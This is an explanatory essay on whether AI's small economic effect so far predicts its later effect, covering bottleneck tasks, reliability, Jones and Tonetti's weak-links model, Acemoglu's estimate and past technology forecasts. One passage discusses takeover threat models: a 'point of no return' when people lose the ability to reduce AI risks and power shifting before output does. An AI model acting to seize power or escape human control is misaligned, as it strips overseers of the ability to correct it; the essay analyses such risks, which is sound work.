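Outside knowledge sets a firm upper limit on AI adoption but not on AI's economic effect. At most 100 percent of workers can use AI, but the effect on output also depends on how much they use it. AI use made up about 6 percent of working hours in mid-2026, and that share could level off at 10 percent or at 80. To narrow that range, we would need to know which tasks the models will be able to do and how many bottleneck tasks will remain.

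## Can a small effect now and a very large one later come from the same process?

Yes. AI could take over tasks at a steady rate, raise output very little for decades, and then raise it enormously within a few years. Bottleneck tasks, small gains in reliability, or AI that speeds up its own development can all produce this pattern. But economists who expect modest growth also point to bottlenecks, because tasks that nobody manages to automate can hold output down for a very long time.

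### Bottleneck tasks

Suppose a product requires 100 tasks, each takes a worker one hour, and the product is worthless if any of them is left out. A worker then makes one unit in 100 hours. If AI does 50 of the tasks at no cost, the worker needs only 50 hours per unit, so output per worker doubles. With 90 tasks automated it rises 10-fold, and with 99 tasks 100-fold. If output per worker was 1 before automation, then

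output per worker = 1 / (1 − share of tasks automated)

Yes. Suppose a job consists of 100 tasks that take an hour each, and AI takes over two of them every year. Each task automated saves one hour, but that hour is a larger share of the work when fewer hours are left. Output per worker therefore grows by 2 percent in the first year, 4 percent in the 26th and 25 percent in the 46th, and it doubles in the 49th. An economist who studied the first 20 years would find unremarkable growth of 2 to 3 percent a year, even though AI was taking over tasks as quickly then as it would later.

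This example assumes that workers can switch to the remaining tasks and that customers want 100 times as much of the product. It also leaves out materials, land and energy, any of which could become the next bottleneck.

### Reliability

A model's success rate on long jobs can improve much faster than its success rate on single steps. Suppose one mistake ruins a job and mistakes are independent. The chance of finishing is then the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

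| Success per step | 20-step job | 100-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An improvement from 95 to 99 percent on a test of single steps looks small. For a firm whose jobs have 100 steps, it turns a tool that almost never finishes them into one that finishes more than a third of them. Even then, someone has to check every result, which is the bottleneck Frey describes. Much of the saving may come only when the model is reliable enough for the firm to check just a sample.

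Real mistakes don't follow this formula exactly. A model that errs in 5 percent of steps but corrects four out of five of those errors is effectively 99 percent reliable per step. But a model that misinterprets its instructions may get many steps wrong at once.

Firms can also divide a job between AI and people, but handing work back and forth takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds that the gains depend on the order of the tasks as well as on how many AI can do. For example, a job might have ten six-minute steps, five of which AI can do, and each hand-off to the AI might take a person three minutes. If the AI's steps alternate with the person's, there are five hand-offs and the person's time falls from 60 minutes to 45. If the AI's steps come one after another, there is one hand-off and the person's time falls to 33 minutes. More reliable models can do more steps in a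 row, so they save people time on hand-offs as well as on the steps themselves.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and design better models. If the better models then do more of this research, the next generation arrives sooner. AI can also raise revenue, which pays for more chips.

Tom Davidson estimated the strength of this loop in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to 100 percent. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. In his main scenario, the transition took about 12 years if only people did the research and about 5 years if AI helped. When he varied the uncertain inputs, the median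 was about 3 years, but the transition took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

Davidson's model measures what AI could do and leaves out delays in putting it to use. He chose not to define the transition by economic growth, partly because bottlenecks might keep GDP far behind AI's capabilities.

The loop can also fail. Each improvement may make the next one harder to find, and progress slows if the difficulty rises faster than the research effort. Experiments need chips, and new chip factories take years to build. Research may also contain tasks that AI can't do. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do extremely fast, though people still have to decide which matrix to invert. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several models in which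 such tasks limit growth, and one in which growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough.

### When the bottlenecks stay

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti call bottleneck tasks "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much GDP would rise if machines could do some of the economy's tasks in unlimited quantities:

GDP after / GDP before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

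Here s is the share of GDP currently spent on those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and when it is 1 or above, no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 1 percent. By one estimate, cognitive labour is a third of GDP, and an unlimited supply of it would raise GDP by 18 percent.

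The gain is much smaller than in the 100-task example partly because displaced workers stay idle in the formula. If all the cognitive workers moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of about 48 percent. The table compares the two calculations.

| Share automated | Output in fixed proportions, if workers move | Output in the weak-links formula, if nobody moves |
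|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 7.2 times |

The results also depend heavily on σ. If σ is 0.75, unlimited cognitive labour would multiply GDP by 3.4 instead of raising it by 18 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a more pessimistic calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives the same result if σ is 0.2.

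As historical evidence for weak links, Jones notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year. This shows how little one abundant input can do alone, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that might also replace most of the other inputs.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with automation producing new ideas and ideas producing more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been without the acceleration. In one of the simulation's three versions, some tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to a low rate. In another, machines take over every task, and growth explodes. The third lies between them. The three paths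 are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so in this model we can't use slow growth today to predict which one the economy will follow.

A faster simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as computers have. In the version Jones presented in May 2026, economic growth reaches about 7 percent by 2030 and 13 percent by 2040. AI's small impact so far is evidence against this path, at least on its original dates. In the March version of the paper, growth is already above 4 percent at the start of the simulation, but American GDP grew by only 2.2 percent in 2025.

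Whether growth explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly ideas and automation reinforce each other. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at

long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

They estimate Φ at 0.95 for American private business as a whole. At that value, with population growth of 1 percent a year, growth would eventually settle at 19 percent, though only after a very long time. If Φ were 0.8, growth would settle at 4 percent. They estimate Φ at 2.06 for the computer sector, and growth has no limit when Φ is above 1. They can't estimate Φ precisely enough from their data to tell which of these outcomes to expect. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over in the past, and they call this a "heroic measurement".

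*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to the weak-links assumption. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects automation sooner than Jones does, and therefore growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI automation, also represents the fit between human and AI labour with one constant number, a choice its documentation calls "quite simplified". If people reorganise work around its scarce parts, σ could rise over time and the weak links would matter less.

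### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known forecast of a small effect comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who circulated it in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, calculates the gain over about ten years from a short formula:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, Acemoglu took from earlier research that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and that using it would be profitable for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14 percent on these tasks, total factor productivity would rise by roughly 0.6 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

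Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same approach with different inputs and got 0.7 points a year. Such a large difference can easily arise because the formula multiplies several uncertain numbers. *AI Economics* (2026) breaks the formula into four factors: the share of tasks AI can do, the fraction worth automating, labour's share of costs and the gain per task. Raising each by 60 percent makes the result more than six times as large.

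American workers think AI saved them 2.2 percent of their hours in 2026, which already suggests higher inputs than Acemoglu used. Labour receives a little over half of business output, so that saving would be worth about 1.2 percent of output, twice the total Acemoglu estimated for the decade. Workers may overestimate the saving, and not all of it becomes output, but the comparison suggests that his estimate is no longer a safe upper limit.

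*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses three paths for AI's abilities up to 2030 (modest, substantial and extreme) instead of fixed inputs. Even on the modest path, AI adds up to half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030, but it raises unemployment by only a tenth of a point. The paper presents these paths as illustrations, so it doesn't show which one is likely.

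Acemoglu's formula can't produce an effect that grows faster than the cost saving, because it treats the saving as an equal gain in productivity. That is accurate when the saving is small. Cutting costs by 5 percent lets the same resources produce 5.3 percent more, but cutting costs by 90 percent lets them produce ten times as much. The formula also leaves out AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy after setting aside its most important channels. The calculation is reasonable as a ten-year estimate for tools that do a few percent of tasks, but it can't be used to estimate what happens if AI does most of them.

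All this weakens the inference from a small effect now to a small effect later. Anyone who expects the effect to stay small has to explain why the important bottlenecks will remain, and expecting a boom requires explaining why they will disappear. An upward-bending curve doesn't supply either explanation. Jones expects AI to bring far more change between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, though he expects it to come gradually.

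### Would GDP give a warning?

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicts that growth will speed up before AI has its most extreme effects. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent today. He reasons that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the economy.

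Christiano thinks today's ordinary growth is evidence that the most extreme changes are still some years away. But growth might speed up only shortly before those changes. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on GDP until it was nearly transformative. A reply to that post gives the example of AI that substitutes perfectly for people and whose output triples every year. The table shows the results, with human output fixed at 1 and years counted from when AI's output matches it.

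| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.8% |
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2.4% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the four years to year 0, and any ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so Christiano's prediction barely holds. Yet five years before output doubles in a single year, AI adds only 0.8 percentage points to growth, too little to stand out in national statistics. If AI's output grew faster than threefold a year, total output might not double over four years before it doubled in one.

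Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, rejects the prediction. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, he expects world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly. He thinks regulation and slow adoption would keep earlier AI from doubling the economy in four years. He notes that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy causes the rest of the delay. Governments could also greatly raise output by opening borders and allowing more housing, but they don't, and he expects them to obstruct houses built by AI too.

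Yudkowsky also argues that a slightly worse version of a technology can have a much smaller effect. In a nuclear reactor, the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average and grows if it leads to 1.001. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have had nothing close to a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano argues that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas companies work directly on making AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. He also said that Yudkowsky's views, as far as they implied anything about 2015 to 2020, had been "much more wrong than right".

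Yudkowsky's forecast is consistent with ordinary growth until the last moment, so the lack of a boom is no evidence against it. The lack of a boom is also little evidence for it, because people who expect AI to fizzle out predict ordinary growth too.

Kokotajlo takes a less definite position than Yudkowsky. He thinks forecasters should care most about a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could come before, during or after an acceleration in growth, because the two may require different AI abilities. Speeding up the world economy might require AI to do 30 percent of human tasks at a lower cost than people. A system that cost a million dollars a day would be far too expensive for that, but a political faction might still pay for it. Factories and robots also take years to build, while political power can shift quickly, as when Hernán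 Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

Jones expects the economic gains to come slowly but agrees that serious harm could come sooner, because an attacker has to break only one of an economy's weak links, while fast growth needs all of them to work well. His example is a bad actor using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Someone who waited for faster growth before worrying about European power would have waited too long.

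The example has limits. No government was collecting GDP figures in 1700, and most estimates of output in earlier centuries go back to the work of one economist, Angus Maddison, according to Asterisk's *GDP: We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It*. World totals could also hide a change in the conquering countries. For example, Britain's population more than doubled between 1500 and 1700, while the world's grew by less than half. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on such analogies, since other cases might fit AI better. The conquests show that power can shift before world output does, but they don't show how likely this is with AI.

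In 2020 Kokotajlo also accepted that the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better indicator than world output. The money AI companies make has grown very quickly since then, so by that measure AI now has a visible impact.

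## When did small early effects mislead observers, and when were they a fair warning?

Small early effects misled people about mobile phones, the internet and solar power, which all grew far beyond what their doubters expected. They were a fair warning for self-driving cars and AI in radiology, where people who expected little change over the next several years were right. Forecasters of nuclear power made a different mistake by extrapolating its fast early growth.

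To make the cases easier to compare, we describe for each one what people could see at the time, what they concluded, what happened, and which fact available then would have been a better guide.

### Mobile phones

In the best-known story about a missed technology, the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T in the early 1980s that mobile phones would have about 900,000 users by 2000. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* dates the forecast to 1980 and says it covered the United States, which ended up with 109 million subscribers. So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* says it covered the whole world, and its title mentions smartphones, which did not exist in the early 1980s.

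The evidence for this story is weak. Most versions seem to go back to a 1999 article in The Economist, *Cutting the Cord*, which appeared nearly twenty years after the event and did not name a document. In that version, the forecast covered the world, and the consultants based it on heavy handsets, short battery life, patchy coverage and expensive calls. The forecast also can't be the whole reason AT&T missed the early market, because its 1984 breakup gave its mobile business to the new regional telephone companies. AT&T returned to the market ten years later through an acquisition.

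There is better evidence that other forecasters made the same mistake. According to RCR Wireless News, a trade paper, many early forecasts predicted fewer than 1 million American cellular subscribers in 1990, on the assumption that only 1 or 2 percent of people would ever want the service. The paper reports that the service started in October 1983 and had 1 million subscribers in less than four years and more than 13 million after ten.

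Forecasters in the early 1980s could have seen the demand for mobile phones in the waiting lists for car phones. In 1976 Bell's older car-phone system in New York had room for fewer than 600 customers, and several thousand more were waiting, even though the phones were bolted into cars and often had no free channel.

Forecasters in 1993 underestimated the market just as badly as their predecessors, but with less excuse, because the number of subscribers had already grown by about 50 percent a year for six years. Dataquest (1996), a market research firm, counted 23.6 million subscribers in 1994 and 32.1 million in 1995, a rise of 36 percent.

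### The internet

In Newsweek in February 1995, the astronomer Clifford Stoll predicted that online shops and newspapers would not replace ordinary ones, partly because online trade was still so small. If online business was the future, he asked, why did his local mall do more trade in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month? Stoll had used computer networks for two decades, and his comparison may well have been right. He also complained that there was no trustworthy way to pay online, and that he had spent 15 minutes sifting through irrelevant files for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar.

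People were already working on both problems Stoll complained about. The previous August, a customer had bought a CD over the internet with an encrypted credit card number. The number of computers connected to the internet also grew from about 2.2 million in January 1994 to about 4.9 million a year later. Stoll compared the size of online trade with that of a mall, but the growth of online trade would have been more informative.

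The enthusiasts were wrong too. Futurologists in the 1990s predicted that everyone would do all their shopping online within a couple of years, as The Economist recalls in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024). The stock market crashed in 2000, and 135 large dotcom companies failed. Online sales were still only about 2.5 percent of American retail trade in 2005, and took another twenty years to reach roughly 16 percent. For the first ten years, Stoll's view of online shopping was more accurate than theirs, although he was wrong about the long run.

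The economist Paul Krugman wrote in the magazine Red Herring in 1998 that the internet's growth would soon slow drastically. He predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's. Metcalfe's law holds that a network's value rises with the square of its number of users, because n people can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Krugman disagreed because he thought the people in most of those pairs have nothing to say to each other.

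That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that growth will stop. Each person needs only a few worthwhile connections, and many people went online to read, shop or search, not to talk to strangers. Fewer than half of American adults used the internet when he wrote, and about two-thirds did by 2005.

Krugman did better on productivity. The computer boom faded at about the time he named, and productivity growth stayed slow even when almost everyone was online. Information technology had added far more to that boom than fax machines could have, but its contribution included chips, software and computers that had little to do with the internet. If Krugman had predicted only that the internet would not permanently raise economic growth, his forecast would look good today. (He later said that he had meant to be provocative.)

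The internet is a warning for both sides of the argument about AI, because it shows that a technology can change shopping, news and most office work without having a lasting effect on national productivity growth.

### Solar power

In 2010, solar panels produced less than 0.2 percent of the world's electricity. Each new edition of the World Energy Outlook, published by the International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich countries on energy, started from the latest, higher figure for yearly installations and then projected that they would stay about flat. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a graph by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares these projections with what happened.

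The International Energy Agency's solar projections were far too low. Its main scenario in 2010 projected about 180 gigawatts of capacity in 2024. The world passed that level in early 2015 and had roughly 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The agency's 2018 baseline scenario had yearly additions falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The industry installed about 135 gigawatts in 2020, during the pandemic, and about 600 in 2024.

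The agency has a partial defence. It calls these projections scenarios, not forecasts, and its main scenario included only policies governments had adopted or announced. Solar power depended heavily on subsidies in 2010, so it was reasonable to ask what would happen without new ones. But commercial forecasters, who were free to guess at future policies, were also too low. Wood Mackenzie's 2019 forecast, cited in PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, had yearly installations levelling off at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024. BloombergNEF forecast 124 to 157 gigawatts for 2021 and later raised this to 160 to 209.

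The best guide was the price of solar panels, which for decades had fallen by about 20 percent every time the total number produced doubled. More sales lowered prices, and lower prices attracted more buyers, so there was a reason to expect growth to continue even if governments reduced their support. Part of the IEA's error also came from its assumptions about borrowing costs. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* reports that a major update to those assumptions in 2020 significantly raised the agency's expectations for renewables.

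Forecasters make the same mistake outside technology. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the United Nations, which repeatedly projected that birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling.

### Nuclear power

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 reactors to be running in the United States by 2000, but only 104 were.

In the early 1970s, nuclear power's visible impact and growth supported the optimism about it. Its share of American electricity rose from about 1 percent in 1970 to more than 4 percent in 1973, and utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 alone. But utilities later cancelled more than a hundred reactors, including every one they ordered after 1973 and before the end of the century.

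Much of the error came from overestimating demand for electricity. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, and at that rate it would have multiplied by six between 1973 and 2000, but it only doubled. If the commission had been right about everything except demand, the country would have needed about 320 reactors instead of 1,000. The rest of the gap, another factor of three, arose because nuclear power's share of the market was much smaller than expected.

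Cost was the main reason, and it was already a problem. The Congressional Budget Office later found that, excluding interest, reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice their original estimates to build, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost almost four times theirs. Utilities were finishing the first group in the early 1970s, so they could see that each generation of plants was costing more than the last. Solar panels, by contrast, became cheaper with each generation.

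A quarter of a century after the forecast date of 2000, the United States has slightly fewer nuclear reactors than it had then, so nuclear power there was not simply late. But France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power within two decades of deciding to build, so the American result did not reflect a limit of the technology itself.

### Self-driving cars

Ford said in 2016 that it would have fully driverless cars carrying passengers by 2021. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. At the time, people could see impressive demonstrations, several billion dollars of investment and many test cars with a human behind the wheel.

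The safety driver was the most useful clue, because a car that needs one saves no labour however well it drives. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist quoted in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), recalls that early self-driving cars needed twice as many people as an ordinary car. The last rare situations that require a driver are the hardest to eliminate. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said in March 2016 that the wait might be three years or thirty. He expected the cars to come first to places with good weather and easy roads, and then spread.

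This is roughly what happened. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. It now operates in 15 American cities and gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

Waymo's service is real but still small and expensive. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo brought in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, though some of that loss belongs to other businesses. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from regulators' data that Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier. But 47.9 percent of the miles its cars drove there in the third quarter had no rider aboard, and remote staff had to help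 a car about four times per hundred rides.

Its cars covered 33.3 million miles in California that quarter. Californians drive more than 300 billion miles a year, so this was about 0.04 percent of the quarter's total. A statistician studying statewide traffic or drivers' jobs would find no effect, though someone on a street corner in San Francisco would see several driverless cars go by.

The promises of driverless cars by 2020 were wrong about timing, but probably right that the cars would eventually arrive. In 2019, someone could have correctly predicted from the absence of driverless cars that few people would ride in one in the next five years, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that the technology would never work.

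### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. Some retellings leave out his hedge, quoted in Inside Story, that "it might be ten years".

Ten years later, the number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10 percent, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Hospitals and clinics were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026. Training programmes offered 1,241 places that year, 31 more than the year before, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection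 that employment in radiology will grow by another 5 percent between 2024 and 2034.

Hinton's technical claim held up much better than his career advice. By 2017, Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a free AI model could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Later products beat radiologists in tests on hundreds of diseases. In 2025 Hinton clarified that he had been speaking only about image analysis.

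People often explain the result by saying that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study from 2012, four years before the prediction, in which staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36 percent of their time reading images. This is only part of the explanation. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. If AI had taken over all the reading, and the other 64 percent of the work had grown in line with caseloads, hospitals would have needed 1.25 × 0.64 = 0.8 times as many radiologists, a fall of one-fifth. The fall would have been larger for radiologists who work remotely and do little except read scans.

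Radiologist employment rose because AI did not take over the reading of scans. A model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. Most models look for one finding in one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them in a normal day. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone.

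Observers in 2016 already had good reason to expect such trouble. American regulators had approved software for spotting breast cancer on mammograms in 1998, after it did well in trials. Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 it was helping to read about 74 percent of the country's mammograms. But in a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted the software did 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer.

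So for ten years the lack of any visible effect on radiologists' jobs was a better guide than the models' test scores. Its implications for the next ten are less clear. Moriarity thinks AI in health care is about where self-driving cars were in 2010, which would make Hinton early rather than wrong. Some obstacles could also last longer than others, because better models may work in every hospital but can't by themselves change what Medicare pays for.

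### The failures that lists leave out

Writers who play down AI's small impact so far often cite other technologies that started slowly, but they choose ones we remember because they succeeded, such as mobile phones, electricity and the computer. They rarely mention home 3D printers, carbon nanotubes or Web3 (a plan to rebuild the internet around cryptocurrencies), which also had little effect in their early years.

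Lists of important technologies that started slowly prove little. Suppose 100 technologies all start slowly and 20 of them become important. A slow start doesn't help predict which 20, because the other 80 started slowly too. But someone who studies only the 20 successes will find that they all started slowly, and may mistake that for a good sign.

Lists of mistaken sceptics have the same defect, because they leave out the sceptics who were right. Stoll's column is famous because he was wrong, but no one now has reason to quote a writer who correctly said in 2014 that few households would ever want a 3D printer.

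To avoid this bias, researchers need a list made before the outcomes were known. The consulting firm Gartner has published one every year since 1995, in a chart that places new technologies on a "hype cycle" running from early excitement through a "trough of disillusionment" to widespread use. The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed twenty years of these charts in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). According to the summary in *Worth Reading* (2020), he concluded that many technologies die, others make progress when nobody is watching, and some major ones have become mainstream without anyone noticing.

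The Economist extended Mullany's work in 2024 and estimated that only about a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, from excitement to disappointment to widespread use. Six in ten of those that fall into the trough of disappointment do not recover. These figures imply that out of 100 technologies, about 50 fall into the trough, and 20 of those recover while 30 don't. The other 50 avoid the trough, and some, like cloud computing, rise in a fairly straight line.

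Most technologies that go through a period of disappointment don't recover, but an estimated 40 percent do. The estimate is rough. The critic David Gerard points out that some technologies vanish from one edition of Gartner's hype cycle chart to the next, and that smartphones first appeared in 2006 already near the end of the cycle, without having gone through the period of excitement. A technology that disappears from the chart may have failed, or may have become too ordinary to mention. Gartner also chooses technologies that people are already talking about, which leaves out the ones nobody noticed.

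The Economist's article itself shows how hard it is to judge a technology early. It cited Census Bureau data showing that 5.1 percent of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4 percent earlier in 2024, and suggested "easy come, easy go" as a guide to AI's future. By the end of 2025 the Census figure was about 18 percent. Part of the rise came from the bureau widening its question, but companies had clearly not stopped using AI.

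In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had named in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. A panel of experts he consulted judged that fewer than half had arrived in time. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computing and communications were right, which Albright attributes to long, steady trends of falling cost and rising capability. Because Kahn and Wiener listed only things they expected to happen, the study measures how often optimists were wrong, but not how often sceptics were.

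The IEA's projections of renewable energy erred in the other direction. *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* examines every World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022. According to pv magazine, it found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were mostly accurate, but its projections of renewable energy, especially solar, were far too low. The agency did well on a large quantity that changes slowly and badly on a small one that was growing fast, so general pessimism or poor forecasting doesn't explain the error. AI's economic effect may also be small and growing fast.

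### Signs that separated the two groups

The table compares the six technologies on three signs that people could have checked at the time.

| Technology and period | Cost to the customer | Repeat use by paying customers | Growth in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones, 1983–93 | Falling | Millions of subscribers | Fast, mostly by customers |
| Internet, 1995–98 | Falling | Millions of subscribers | Fast, by customers and investors |
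| Solar power, 2010–18 | Falling steeply | Yes, with subsidies | Fast, by customers |
| Nuclear power, early 1970s | Rising | Few utilities had yet run a large reactor for long | Fast, mostly orders for future plants |
| Self-driving cars, 2016–19 | A safety driver on top of the car | Hardly any | Fast, mostly by investors |
| AI in radiology, 2016 | Cheap software, but a doctor still read the scan | Widespread only for mammograms, with a subsidy | Modest |

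The two groups differ most clearly in whether costs were falling. In all three wrongly dismissed cases, the same service cost customers less each year. In the other three, the full cost of the service was rising or still included paying the person the technology was supposed to replace.

Repeat use is also a good sign, but a less reliable one. People who pay for something a second time know what they are getting, whereas a utility that ordered its first large reactor in 1973 did not. But radiologists used mammogram software for years, and Medicare paid them to use it, even though it didn't help them find more cancer. Subsidies also helped solar power, so they don't show that a technology is bad, but they do make its use weaker evidence that it is good.

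Total spending hardly separates the groups, because it grew quickly in five of the six cases. Spending by satisfied customers is informative, but investors' money mostly reflects what they expect, which can be wrong, as when they expected driverless cars by 2020.

Generative AI has some of the signs of the first group. Customers keep paying, the model companies' revenue is growing fast, and competition is pushing prices down. But in much professional work someone still has to check the output, as a safety driver had to watch the road. These signs suggest that AI's small impact so far is a poor reason to expect its impact to stay small, but a better reason to doubt that AI will soon replace whole occupations.

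Six cases are very weak evidence for any such rule. Suppose each technology has a 50 percent chance of having some trait unrelated to success. That trait will be present in all three successes and absent from all three disappointments one time in 64. Someone who looks through 20 such traits has a 27 percent chance of finding at least one that separates the groups perfectly. These six cases are also famous because the forecasts failed so badly, and it is easy to pick out the right signs when one already knows the outcomes. A fairer test would score every item on a complete old list, such as Kahn and Wiener's from 1967, using only what people knew at the time.

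## Is adoption slow because organisations are slow, or because the models cannot yet do the work?

Both slow organisations and weak models hold back adoption, but in different places. In software and inside the AI companies, few organisational barriers limit the use of a good model, and use rose sharply when the models improved, so weak models had probably been the main obstacle. Typical firms now have the same tools but use them much less, so organisational barriers explain more of the gap.

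The answer decides whether flat productivity figures are evidence about the models at all.

### The case that the models are too weak

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that adoption is slow because models lack the abilities most work requires. He calls the diffusion lag explanation "cope", meaning a comforting excuse.

He borrows a comparison from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. New technologies may take decades to spread, but skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants start contributing almost at once. They take an existing job or start a business, and learn as they go. An AI that could do the same would, like them, not need anyone to redesign the economy for it.

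Patel thinks firms should find such an AI easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes. Hiring people is also risky because employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones, whereas a firm that has found one good AI worker can run more copies of it.

The comparison is less convincing for jobs where even skilled people need a licence. A surgeon who moves abroad may wait years for permission to perform an operation she has done a thousand times. An AI can't hold a licence at all, and rules on who may make the final reading of a scan have helped to keep radiologists in work. But most office jobs need no licence, and for those the comparison is a serious problem for the claim that the models are ready.

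Patel thinks the models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has a hundred other small tasks, so training a model for every one would cost more than it saved. A person can learn each task from a colleague's explanation.

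He sees AI companies' spending as further evidence. They pay for practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or build a financial spreadsheet, and much of this would be pointless if the models could soon learn such skills on the job. He accepts that teaching common tools once for all customers is efficient, but says most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company.

Patel expects AI's effects to grow. He expects that within ten or twenty years AI will learn as people do, and thinks most people underestimate how much difference that will make.

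### Revenue as a gauge of ability

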